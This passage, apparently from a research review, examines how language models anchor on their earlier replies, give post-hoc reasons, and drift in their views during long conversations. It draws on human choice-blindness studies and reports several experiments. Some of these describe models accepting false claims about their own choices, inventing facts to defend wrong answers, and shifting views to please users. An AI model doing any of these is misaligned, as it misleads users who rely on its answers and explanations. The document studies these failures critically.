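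The result is evidence against the simplest kind of anchoring, in which an answer influences the model equally whoever gave it. It also makes blind copying less likely. Kumaran and colleagues list changes only to the user's second message, so the answer letter seems to have stayed in the same place. If it did, a mechanism that only matched "My answer is b" with "My final answer is:" should have worked just as well under the new label.

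Rationally, the label should have had the opposite effect, because a model's own answer gives it no new information, while another model's answer is at least partly independent evidence and might. Gemma relied on its own answer and ignored the other model's.

However, the new message changed more than the name. It also said that the other model's accuracy was "unknown", a warning the model never received about its own answers. Gemma was very sensitive to the adviser's stated accuracy, so this warning could explain much of the result. The message also gave the model the option to change "the original answer of LLM 1" instead of its own. Correcting someone else's work is a different task from reconsidering one's own, and the wording may have made keeping the answer seem less like the default. A cleaner experiment would change only the name.

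Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, ran such a comparison on a different task. They showed 40 model versions the same proposed answers, changing only one line that attributed each answer either to the model itself or to another model. The models rated an answer about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as their own, but the label did not make them less likely to correct it. In the matched trials, all 34 versions with enough data corrected every wrong answer under both labels. Perfect scores leave no room for a difference, but a separate test on 60 harder reasoning questions also found almost none. Across 18 versions, final accuracy after seeing a wrong answer differed by 0.11 percentage points between the labels, with an interval from −1.25 to 1.45.

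So Gemma's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier answer may appear only on questions where a model has little evidence, or only with the experiment's wording. Finding out which would require asking Kumaran and colleagues' uncertain questions with Satla and Nagaraj's one-line change.

### From one answer to a different question

Asking a model the same question twice cannot show whether it uses its first answer as a premise, because it can repeat that answer without drawing a new conclusion. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) asked 22 open models pairs of different questions about the same thing. One pair was "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to the first question and measured how this changed the probability that it would answer yes to the second.

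In 15 of the 19 models with post-training, an earlier yes made a later yes less likely for more than half of the pairs. Copying would instead make the second answer more likely to match the first. Some of this decrease could be good reasoning, since an activity that counts as a sport is perhaps less likely to be mainly a hobby.

One model's results cast doubt on the idea that a model uses its earlier answer as a premise. Armstrong gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 two different system prompts (standing instructions at the start of a conversation). When the instructions asked it to answer as a member of the public in a survey, an earlier yes made a later yes more likely in 12 percent of pairs. When they asked it to be a helpful assistant, the figure was 81 percent. Whether a sport can be mainly a hobby does not depend on who is answering, so a model reasoning from its earlier answer should not have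 reversed its conclusions when the instructions changed. The earlier answer affected the later one through neither copying nor sound inference. Armstrong wrote the first answers himself and allowed only yes or no, so a model might behave differently after giving its own reasoned answers.

### Evidence that arrives in pieces

In conversation, people often give information bit by bit. Suppose a user asks what a borrower owes for three late books, then adds that the fine is 20 cents a day per book and that the books are ten days late. The model answers $6. The user then mentions that one is a children's book, and that children's books carry no fine. The right answer is now $4. A model that still answers $6, or uses that figure in later calculations, relies too much on its earlier reply and too little on the new information.

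Lin and colleagues call it self-anchored drift when a model makes guesses in its replies before it has all the information, and those guesses distort its final answer. They measured it with a test developed by Laban and colleagues that presents the same problem as one complete message, as a list of separate facts in one message, or as one fact per turn, with the model replying each time. Only the last reply counts. On maths problems, Qwen3-8B scored 90.2 percent with the complete message, 87.4 percent with the list and 65.9 percent with one fact per turn. Breaking the problem into facts therefore lowered the score by 2.8 points, and spreading those facts over a conversation lowered it by another 21.5.

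To check that the model's own replies were part of the cause, Lin and colleagues examined 537 finished conversations in which the model had earlier committed to a wrong answer. In 324 of them, it gave that answer at least as much probability as the right one, even though it now had all the facts. Masking the earlier commitments shifted these cases clearly towards the right answer and had almost no effect on the other 213. Replacing the early replies with neutral phrases of the same length, such as "Message received", also brought the model's predictions closer to those it made from the complete message.

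*The Cost of Conversation* (Suresh, Sonale and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 18 models that answered questions about videos. The video frames stayed in the input throughout, so a model could always check an early guess against them. Models kept 97.0 percent of their single-paragraph accuracy when the clues came as a list, but only 75.2 percent when the clues came one per turn. When Suresh and colleagues deleted a model's earlier replies and asked for the final answer again, all six models they tested improved, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points. Repeating the whole question at the end also helped, so the replies were not the only cause.

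They also tested how much the final answer depended on the video by greying out the frames that contained the relevant evidence. This did less damage in conversations that kept the model's replies than when the model got all the clues at once, and deleting the replies made the evidence matter more again. So the models were partly basing their answers on their earlier replies instead of the video. This result is better evidence of anchoring or copying than a drop in accuracy, which confusion could also cause.

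The loss varies widely between models. In the video test, InternVL3.5-8B lost 42 percent of its single-paragraph accuracy from taking turns, on top of what it lost from the list. GPT-5.4 lost 19 percent, Grok 4.3 lost 8 percent and o3 lost 6 percent. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports that models that do well with a complete prompt do not necessarily hold up best in conversation. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), spreading a task over several turns lowered the accuracy of eight models by 36 points on average, but GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85 percent accuracy on programming tasks. Those two models did less well on database, action and maths tasks.

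The same experiment tested whether models keep track of which statements still stand. The user proposed a change to the task and then either accepted or rejected it. Rejected changes lowered accuracy by 8 points, although they should have made no difference. In Hamblin's dialogue model, a rejected change is still in the transcript but no longer in the commitment store, and the models did not reliably tell the two apart.

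### Training a model to answer from the evidence

Deleting a model's replies is a crude remedy, because users often refer back to them. Lin and colleagues instead used a method they call canonical-context on-policy distillation, which trains the model to give the answer it would have given if it had received all the facts in one message.

The method uses two copies of the same model. The "teacher", whose weights stay fixed, reads the complete problem. The "student" reads the conversation, including its own early guesses, and writes a final answer. At each token of that answer, the training program compares the probabilities that the two copies give to the next token, and adjusts the student to reduce the difference. The measure of difference is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

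D = Σ s(y) log [s(y) / t(y)],

where s(y) and t(y) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token y. In the example about late books, suppose the student gives 0.7 to "6" and 0.3 to "4", while the teacher gives 0.05 and 0.95. Then D is about 1.50, mostly because the student favours a token that the teacher considers unlikely. If training moves the student to 0.1 and 0.9, D falls to about 0.02. The program makes this comparison only for the final answer. At earlier turns the student did not have all the facts, so it would be wrong to penalise it for not knowing them.

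After training on about 6,000 conversations, all about maths, Qwen3-8B's accuracy with one fact per turn rose from 65.9 to 82.5 percent. Its accuracy with the complete message stayed at 90.2 percent, so the training closed about two thirds of the gap. Its average on five other kinds of task, including programming and summarising, rose from 36.9 to 49.8. Ordinary training on correct final answers did not improve the maths score, which suggests that the comparison with the teacher mattered. Other models gained less in maths, with Llama 3.1 8B improving by 7 points and Qwen3-4B by less than 2.

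The trained model also resisted the planted "checked calculation", scoring 89.3 percent, against 33.0 percent before training. But if it had learned to ignore everything in its own turns, it could no longer build on a sound earlier answer. Lin and colleagues checked this with a version of the task that required the model to use a result from an assistant turn, and accuracy was 82.5 percent, the same as on the original task. That is encouraging but narrow, because a real conversation contains both results worth keeping and guesses worth dropping, with no labels to tell them apart.

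### When later answers need earlier ones

In *Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models*, Atri, Johnson and Hartvigsen (2026) used a public database to build more than a million chains of questions in which a later question makes no sense without the answer to an earlier one. A chain might ask who Britain's prime minister was in 2012 and then who was deputy prime minister "at that time". The researchers compared models that saw their own earlier answers with models that saw the correct answers instead.

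When given correct earlier answers, ChatGPT-4 got the last question right in 51.8 percent of two-question chains and 53.1 percent of five-question chains. These figures fell to 35.2 percent and 12.1 percent when it had its own earlier answers instead, so mistakes built up as the chain grew. The other models showed the same decline, though most of them are older than those in the video test.

ChatGPT-4 still answered more questions correctly when it could see the conversation with its own answers (29.4 percent of all questions) than when it could see only the current question (19.2 percent). In the chains, removing the conversation also removed the year and the person that the next question was about. In the video test, by contrast, removing the model's replies helped, because the user's messages contained every clue and the replies added only guesses.

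A model that carries an error forward in a chain may still be reasoning. Someone who names the wrong prime minister and then correctly names that person's deputy has reasoned from a false premise. The failures with piecemeal evidence are stronger evidence that a model isn't reasoning, because the user has given it what it needs to correct its guess. A model that was reasoning from "$6" should drop that answer when it learns that one book carries no fine.

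Programming conversations contain this more telling kind of error. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models revised their own code over eight turns as the user added requirements. Each new version had to keep doing what the earlier versions did. All six ended with a lower pass rate than at the first turn, and five had their largest losses at the second or third turn. When a model broke something that had worked, it rarely fixed it later, although the original request was still in the conversation.

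## Whether the reasons a model gives for an earlier answer are the ones that produced it

At turn 60, a user asks the assistant why it opposed late fines at turn 4, and it replies that fines keep poor borrowers away. That consideration may have led to its earlier answer, or the reply may be a post-hoc justification, a reason the model composed after settling on that answer. Psychologists studied this problem in people for decades before chat models existed, and researchers have since adapted one of their methods to models.

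### People who explain choices they did not make

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but when the experimenters asked why, nobody mentioned position. When the experimenters suggested that position had affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

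In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered unrelated questions. Those who had memorised "ocean" and "moon", for example, were expected to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the words doubled the rate of the expected answer, from 10 to 20 percent. The students could still recall the word pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

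These explanations may have been partly right. Nisbett and Wilson concede that the word pairs may have been only one of several causes, and that the shoppers may have denied that position affected their choices to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, objects that sceptics about introspection confuse a decision process with its causes. A shopper might observe her own decision process well without knowing what influenced it. But a user who asks why the assistant opposed fines usually also wants to know what influenced the answer.

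Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their own behaviour much as they would explain a stranger's, by considering what could plausibly have caused it. In several studies, people who had only read a description of the experiment named much the same influences as participants did. Such an explanation can still be correct if the real cause is plausible and easy to notice. A model that explains an earlier answer by rereading it could be right in the same way, without access to the process that produced that answer.

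The stocking study shows that position influenced the group, but not which shoppers it influenced. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect mistaken explanations in individuals. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed only 13 percent of these swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they explained the choice they hadn't made with as much confidence and detail as their real choices.

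Some of the explanations mentioned features that only the swapped-in face had, so those features cannot have been the reason for the choice. Other explanations fitted only the original face. One participant, looking at a solemn woman, gave her smile as the reason for choosing her. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice a swap "choice blindness", but this participant had clearly kept some of the original reason.

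The effect extends to opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) secretly reversed two of each participant's answers to a moral survey. They report that 69 percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and that people often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) ran a similar study of political opinions in Argentina, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, and found that people were less confident in reversed answers even when they had not noticed the reversal.

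### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on people who compare chatbot responses, work that developers rely on in post-training. Fifty online workers each judged 20 pairs of responses. For four of the pairs, the page that asked workers for a reason showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice. The workers missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91 percent).

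Of the 200 explanations, 42 drew on the response the worker had rejected. One worker had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but then praised the swapped text, which calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". Another 69 fitted the response the worker had chosen, and 71 were too vague to fit either. So more workers recalled something of their original reason than invented a reason for the wrong response. Many may also have had no strong preference to defend, since workers agreed with the dataset's existing preferences only 56.1 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent.

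Wu then tested fifteen language models. Each model chose between two responses and explained its choice. The user then calmly thanked it for preferring the other response and asked it to say more. Nine models accepted this false account of their choice in at most 1.5 percent of trials, and the other six in 4.1 to 33.0 percent. In one trial, DeepSeek-V3 called response A "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised it as "focused, clear, and relevant" after the user said it had preferred A.

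In another version, the model's first turn contained only a label for its choice, with no reasons. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim in 51.7 percent of these trials, up from 1.5 percent. Wu concludes that models detect a false claim about their choice through "shallow text matching" rather than by monitoring themselves.

The results support this conclusion only weakly. Removing the reasons raised acceptance significantly in just four of the fifteen models. One model changed in the opposite direction, and six stayed nearly perfect with or without reasons. Those six may simply have read the label, which stayed in the transcript and showed what the model had chosen. Because every model could do this, the experiment could not have revealed self-monitoring in any of them.

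A model that accepted the false claim may have read its own label, noticed the error, and gone along with the user anyway. Wu's results for open disagreement make this plausible. When the user said the other response was much better and the model should reconsider, the median acceptance rate across thirteen models was 91.4 percent. (Wu left out two models because of a coding error.) The user had not misstated the model's choice or given any argument against it.

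Wu also reports that models accepted the false claim more often when their first preference was weak. "Weak" means only that human annotators had preferred the other response, so some of these models may have been accepting the better answer.

The human and model results are hard to compare because the models could still see their original choice and the workers could not. Wang and colleagues' fabricated turns are closer to the human experiment, since the false answer replaced the only record of the original. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to notice most of the fabricated turns and, like Opus 4.1 in Lindsey's forced-word experiment, could make up a reason for an answer it had never given.

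### Defending a wrong answer with claims the model rejects

A model can also invent reasons for an answer that is its own. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime. It said no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is 9685, and 9677 is prime. When they asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 correctly said that it does not.

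Zhang and colleagues put 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Both models nearly always began with yes or no, before showing any work, and GPT-4 got only 16.6 percent of the questions right. The researchers then asked each model separately about the false claims in its explanations. ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent. The models had apparently made these claims to fit the answers they had already given, not because they lacked the knowledge to reject them.

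For the prime numbers, however, the right answer to every check was no, so a model that tends to say no when asked whether one number divides another would also seem to recognise its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues would have needed to include checks with true factors to rule this out.

Asking the models to think step by step before answering greatly reduced their errors, to none on the senator questions, at most 10 percent on the prime number questions and at most 30 percent on the flight questions. This suggests that many of the false claims arose because the models had to justify an answer they had given too early. But in about 95 percent of the cases where GPT-4 still answered wrongly, its reasoning contained a claim it would reject when asked about it separately.

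These results are from 2023, and nobody seems to have published the same ask-separately test on the leading models of 2026. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found a related effect by checking the factual claims in long answers by open models of different sizes. In the smallest Qwen3 model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the version with 8 billion weights, it was 1.71 times as likely.

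Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable is broader than the figures support. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 29 percent of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, which implies about 50 percent after an unsupported one. In the smallest model, the figures were 74 and 80 percent. The larger model made fewer errors in both situations, but its error rate rose more after an error. The first error may not explain all of that rise, because neighbouring claims may be equally hard.

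*MM-Snowball* (2026) studies the effect across several turns of dialogue about an image. The user asks about an object that is not in the picture, for example why a the object is running, and later refers to it with a pronoun. The models in this test tended to stay consistent with the false history rather than the image. Something similar could have happened in the library conversation if the assistant had given a false reason at turn 4 and the user had kept asking about it.

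### Checking a reason in a new conversation

Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests a way to check any reason a model gives. Suppose the assistant says it opposed late fines because they keep poor borrowers away. An experimenter could open a new conversation and ask whether late fines reduce borrowing by poor people, without mentioning the assistant's claim. In another new conversation, she could ask whether that effect, if real, would count against fines.

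A researcher should ask each question several times and in a reversed form, such as whether poor people borrow just as much when a library charges fines. This reveals whether the model tends to say yes or no regardless of the question. She should also include comparable claims that the model did not use as reasons. If it rejects 87 percent of its own false claims but also 80 percent of true ones, the rejections are weak evidence that it recognizes false claims.

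If the model denies that fines affect poor borrowers when it has no earlier answer to defend, it probably made that claim to support its earlier answer. If it agrees that fines affect poor borrowers but doesn't think this counts against them, this was probably not why it opposed fines.

The check does not require the reason to be true. A model may make the same false claim in every new conversation, and that claim can lead it to an answer as easily as a true one, so the check is limited as a way of finding errors. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) reports that models acting as sceptical reviewers found between 51.4 percent (Llama 3 70B) and 87.0 percent (Qwen3.5-397B) of 346 false figures. Without the correct figures, the reviewers had no way to catch a wrong number that looked plausible.

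In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose a similar test for confident errors, checking whether any prompt with the same meaning gets the correct response. If one does, this suggests that the model could have answered correctly but the original wording or context prevented it. However, a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will eventually be right if the experimenter tries enough wordings, so she should record how often it succeeds, not just whether it ever does.

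Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it. "Tide is the best-known detergent" is a sensible reason for naming Tide, and a student could accept it in any conversation, even if the words "ocean" and "moon" had produced the answer. If, to use invented numbers, 95 percent of the reasons that produced an answer pass and 80 percent of post-hoc reasons also pass, then a pass raises the odds that a reason was the real one by only about a fifth, while a failure cuts those odds to a quarter of what they were.

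### Reading the answer before the reasoning

To find out whether a model settled on its answer before producing its reasons, researchers can examine its activations before it writes any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) does this with five small and medium-sized open models. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about Iwo Jima that mentions an iPhone contains an anachronism. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the colon.

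For each model and task, they averaged the activations from questions that the model went on to answer yes, and did the same for no. The difference between the two averages gives a direction,

w = μ_yes − μ_no.

They then measured how closely the activations for each new question pointed in this direction. To test how well this predicted the model's answer, they used the AUC, which is the probability that a random question the model will answer yes scores higher than a random one it will answer no. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction. The AUC was above 0.9 in most cases, so the activations largely predicted the answer before the model had written any reasoning.

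Next, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the activations at every later token, a technique called steering. This often flipped the model's answer, and did so more often than adding random directions of the same length. Some steered models made up facts to support the new answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others stated true facts but drew the wrong conclusion. One correctly inferred that a sports car was older than a jeep and a wagon, then concluded that the sports car was the newest.

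The invented facts suggest that an answer can shape the reasoning that is supposed to lead to it. But steering also damaged the models' reasoning in general. In a random sample of 200 flipped answers, another model classified 108 as containing both a false claim and a conclusion that did not follow. Cox and colleagues also steered the tokens of the final answer, so the steering may have changed some answers directly.

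A reason that a model writes down after reaching an answer can still be the one that produced it. For example, a model may detect at once that iPhones did not exist in 1945, favour "anachronism" because of that, and only then write the reason down. When Cox and colleagues translated their directions into words, they found general concepts such as "impossible" more often than labels for an answer. The activations may therefore contain part of the reason along with the answer.

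Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested something closer to a long conversation. They put an answer to a multiple-choice question into the model's own turn, then asked the model to explain its reasoning and give a final answer. In other versions of the prompt, they attributed the answer to an expert or hid it in a tag. The model switched from the answer it gave without a hint most often when the hint was in its own turn. This fits the choice-supportive bias that Kumaran and colleagues found, but only this version asked the model to explain an answer, which encourages it to defend that answer.

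Mirtaheri and Belkin examined cases in which a model switched its answer but its written reasoning never mentioned the hint. Activations from before the reasoning began predicted a switch about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading all of the reasoning. A reader who sees only the explanation may therefore miss signs of a switch that were present before the model started writing.

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that when the small model Mistral-7B strongly favoured an answer before reasoning, its reasoning was shorter, supported that answer more often, and gave fewer reasons against the alternatives.

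All of these models are small or fairly old, and most were not trained to reason at length before answering. Cox and colleagues tested GPT-OSS 20B, which was trained to do so. On three of the four tasks, its activations predicted the answer considerably less well, and steering hardly changed its answers on any of them. This may mean such models work out more of the answer in their written reasoning, but one model and one steering method are not enough to establish it.

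### Deleting or falsifying the reasoning

Another approach is to change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Cox and colleagues took 50 correct answers for each model and task. In one test, they replaced the reasoning with three dots and asked for the answer. In the other, they had GPT-5 edit the reasoning slightly so that it implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

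| Task | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed, reasoning deleted | Answers changed, reasoning falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Acceptable behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausible sports statements | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Puzzles about order | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Researchers can delete a model's reasoning to test whether the model needs it, or falsify the reasoning to test whether the model follows it. On anachronisms, the models rarely needed the reasoning but usually followed it when it was wrong. Someone who saw only one of these tests might conclude that the reasoning had no effect (from deletion) or that it determined the answer (from falsification).

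In an ordinary run, the model's early leaning and its written reasons point to the same answer, and either might be enough to produce it. A written reason can therefore influence the answer without being necessary for it. The falsification test makes the leaning and the written reasons conflict.

The deletion figures also understate how much the models' answers depended on their reasoning. With only two possible answers, a model choosing at random would still repeat its earlier answer half the time. A change rate of 20 percent could therefore mean that up to 40 percent of the answers depended on the reasoning.

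A model may need its reasoning to reach an answer even when its activations predict that answer. Gemma 2 9B's activations predicted its answers to sports questions with an AUC of 0.96, but 52 percent of its correct answers changed when researchers replaced its reasoning with a row of dots, about the rate expected from guessing. The unusual dots may have caused some of these changes, because the model got 77.8 percent of such questions right with a prompt designed for direct answers.

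An experimenter could apply both tests to the library conversation. She could delete the sentence about poor borrowers from turn 4 and keep only the verdict, or change the sentence so that it favours fines. But if the model wrote the verdict before the sentence, the tests show only how the sentence affects later answers, not how the model reached the verdict.

### Whether a reason composed afterwards can be a real reason

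The philosopher Donald Davidson distinguished a reason that merely makes an action look sensible from the reason someone acted on, which must help cause the action. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) applies this distinction to language models. By Davidson's standard, a reason that first affects the model's processing at turn 60 cannot be the reason for its answer at turn 4. If that answer opposed fines, the later explanation "I opposed fines because they keep poor borrowers away" would be a false report of what produced it, however good the argument is.

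A model can stick to a choice that had no reason behind it, which is a problem for the view that a reason becomes real if the model sticks to it. Shkolnikov had two recent open models pick one of ten options by sampling and put the pick in the transcript. The models' later preferences matched that pick about 99 percent of the time, and their explanations justified whichever option had come up, even though there was no reason to report. In another version, the transcript already contained both a choice and a reason for it, and the models repeated that reason.

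Sticking to an invented reason can also do harm. If GPT-4 had used 13 × 745 = 9677 in later calculations, its consistency would have spread the error.

The case for accepting reasons given after an answer is that people who ask for a reason often want support for the answer rather than an account of how it was reached. A judge may reach a verdict on a hunch and then write an opinion to justify it. Lawyers can still rely on that opinion in the next case, and the judge has to apply it or explain why not. Hamblin's rules for dialogue also let a speaker defend a claim with any reason that supports it, even one she thought of after making the claim.

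People's later preferences can also follow a choice they did not mean to make. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people rejected outcomes they had wanted when they reached them through a wrong movement, and that this changed their later preferences. The effect is not universal. An earlier Swedish study found that reversing people's political answers changed their voting intentions, but Rieznik and colleagues found no such change in Argentina.

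Davidson's standard and the judge's practice are compatible because they concern different answers. A reason that the assistant composes at turn 10 did not cause its answer at turn 4, but it can cause its answer at turn 60. It is then a real reason for the later answer if the model uses it as a premise instead of merely repeating it. The assistant would still be wrong to say that this was why it originally opposed fines. It could more accurately say, "This is the best reason I can see for what I said."

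An experimenter could test this with an answer given without a reason. Suppose the model's answer in turn 4 is only that the library should not charge late fines. She makes many copies of the conversation and asks for the reason in each. The model might answer in some copies that fines keep poor borrowers away, and in others that fines cost more to collect than they bring in. She then asks in every copy about a fine that software could collect at almost no cost. Only the argument about poor borrowers still counts against this fine.

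The copies had the same weights and the same transcript until each sampled a reason, so any systematic difference in their later answers must come from that reason. If the copies that gave the argument about cost are more willing than the others to accept the new fine, the reason is guiding their answers, even though the model composed it after the verdict. If they reject the fine as often as the others and offer a new reason, the verdict is guiding the reasons.

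## Whether a model's stated views survive a long conversation

A reason the assistant writes at turn 10 can guide its answer at turn 60 only if the assistant still accepts it. By then the user may have argued against it, pasted in a long report or kept asking whether the assistant was sure. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such events change a model's stated views.

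### Before and after a debate

In each experiment, a model answered a question, did a task that added a lot of text to the conversation, and then answered the question again. In two of the tasks, a second model tried to change the first one's mind, either in a debate or through ten rounds of one-sided persuasion. The questions for these tasks were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model would grant and another would refuse as unsafe. In the other two tasks, the model worked alone, either reading up to 80,000 words of political writing or doing research on the web. The questions for these were survey items on subjects such as gun control and abortion.

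They also tested whether a model's actions changed. Someone who comes to favour veganism should be more willing to pick a vegan restaurant, for example. The model either said what it would do or chose between software tools that stood for opposing positions, and GPT-5 mini judged which side the choice favoured. The table shows the percentage of stated views and actions that changed. They tested Gemini and Grok only on the reading and research tasks.

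| Model | Debate, views | Debate, actions | Reading, views | Reading, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 |

GPT-5 switched sides on more than half of the questions after ten rounds of debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 switched on about a quarter. Both models date from 2025, and later models may behave differently.

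A switch between two options can hide a small movement or miss a large one, so Geng and colleagues also had the models rate their agreement from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. If y₁ is the rating before the task and y₂ the rating after it, the shift is

s × (y₂ − y₁), where s = +1 if y₁ < 50 and s = −1 if y₁ > 50.

The sign s makes the shift positive whenever the model moves away from its original side. A model that rates "libraries should charge late fines" at 20 before a debate and 45 after it has a shift of +25, as does a model that goes from 80 to 55. A model that goes from 20 to 10 has hardened its view and has a shift of −10. Both models with +25 shifts stay on their original side, while a model that moves from 45 to 55 changes sides with a shift of only +10.

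After debate, GPT-5 shifted by 29.2 points on average and Claude by 19.1. GPT-5 moved only about one and a half times as far as Claude, but it changed sides more than twice as often.

Some of the switches might have happened without any debate, because models sample their answers. If a model picks one side 80 percent of the time, two independent answers will differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent of the time, and the published percentages do not correct for this. Sampling can't have mattered much for GPT-5's political answers, since only 1.7 percent of them changed after it did web research. But Geng and colleagues chose moral and safety questions on which models often disagree, and a single model may have been close to undecided on them too. The 54.7 percent is therefore a poor guide to how easily GPT-5 would give up a view that it states every time.

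The design also counts every change of position the same way, whether the argument behind it was good or bad. Geng and colleagues describe these changes as a hidden risk for users. Some surely are, but a good argument ought to make a difference in a hard moral dilemma, and a model that held its position through all 60 debates would hardly be a reasonable discussant in Krabbe's sense.

The figures also don't show that the model changed in any lasting way. Geng and colleagues asked their questions immediately after each task, when the debate was still in the transcript and the weights were unchanged. The old view might well have come back in a new conversation.

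### What a model says and what it does

In the debate task, Claude's actions changed far more often than its stated views. If both were measured on the same questions, then on at least 15 percent of them Claude acted differently after the debate while its stated view stayed the same. GPT-5's stated views changed more often than its actions, and under the same assumption, its stated view changed without a matching change in action on at least 14 percent of questions.

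Repeating a statement is different from using it as a premise. If an assistant came to support late fines at turn 30, and the user then asked it to draft a borrowing policy, the draft should include them. If it doesn't, the user can still hold the assistant to its stated view, but the assistant didn't use that view in writing the policy.

Geng and colleagues also varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds. The stated views of GPT-5 and Claude changed mostly in the early rounds, while their actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. A user who found the assistant's opinions settled at turn 10 and stopped checking could miss a later change in its actions.

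They explain the gap by proposing that stated views reflect a model's internal representation of a claim, while actions combine that representation with the demands of the task and with safety rules. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't show that statements reflect the representation more directly than actions do, since the model produces both in response to a prompt. Another model also judged which side each choice favoured, so some of the apparent changes in action may be that model's errors.

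### When a change of view is warranted

A model's change of view is warranted if something in the conversation would justify a change that large to a careful, impartial reader. Drift is a change without such a reason. In sycophancy, the model changes its view because the user wants a different answer, which is not a reason to think that answer is true.

One conversation can contain all of these, so an experimenter has to vary them separately. In the library example, she could measure how often the assistant supports late fines in four versions of the conversation. The percentages are invented.

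| Version | Supports late fines |
|---|---|
| New conversation with only the question | 20% |
| Sixty turns on unrelated subjects, user neutral | 28% |
| The same, but the user says she would like fines | 50% |
| The same, user neutral, but she reports that poor borrowers came no more often after twenty branches dropped fines | 55% |

The unrelated turns raised support by 8 points, which is drift. The user's wish, stated without any argument, added 22 points, which is sycophancy. The report from the branches added 27 points, which could be warranted because the report undermines the assistant's reason for opposing fines.

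To judge whether 27 points is too much, the experimenter could give the model the same report in a new conversation. If support rose there from 20 to about 47 percent, the long dialogue had not distorted the model's handling of the evidence. If it rose only to 30 percent, most of the change at turn 60 would need another explanation. Lin and colleagues used a similar comparison when they trained a model to respond to information given piece by piece as it would if the information came in one message.

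The comparison cannot show whether the model is gullible in both settings. Bayes' rule gives an outside standard for how far the model's view should move on questions with known odds, as it did for the latitudes of cities, but a moral dilemma has no agreed odds. The experimenter can still check whether the model is even-handed by giving it an equally good report on the other side, which should move its view about as far in the opposite direction.

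Sycophancy is also sometimes hard to distinguish from a reasonable change of view. If the user runs the library and says she wants fines, her preference may affect which policy would work there. The test is clearest when the question has nothing to do with the user, such as whether fines reduced borrowing in a particular city.

In their persuasion experiments, Geng and colleagues told the persuading model which technique to use, which allows a rough check of this kind. "Information" meant presenting relevant facts, and "elite cues" meant saying that members of a high-status group supported the view. A model that responds to reasons should normally change its view more in response to facts than to endorsements.

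| Model | Sides switched, facts | Sides switched, endorsements | Average shift, facts | Average shift, endorsements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.7% | 64.4% | 29.4 | 31.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.2% | 15.1% | 19.6 | 13.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 8.6 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 37.8% | 42.2% | 18.8 | 25.4 |

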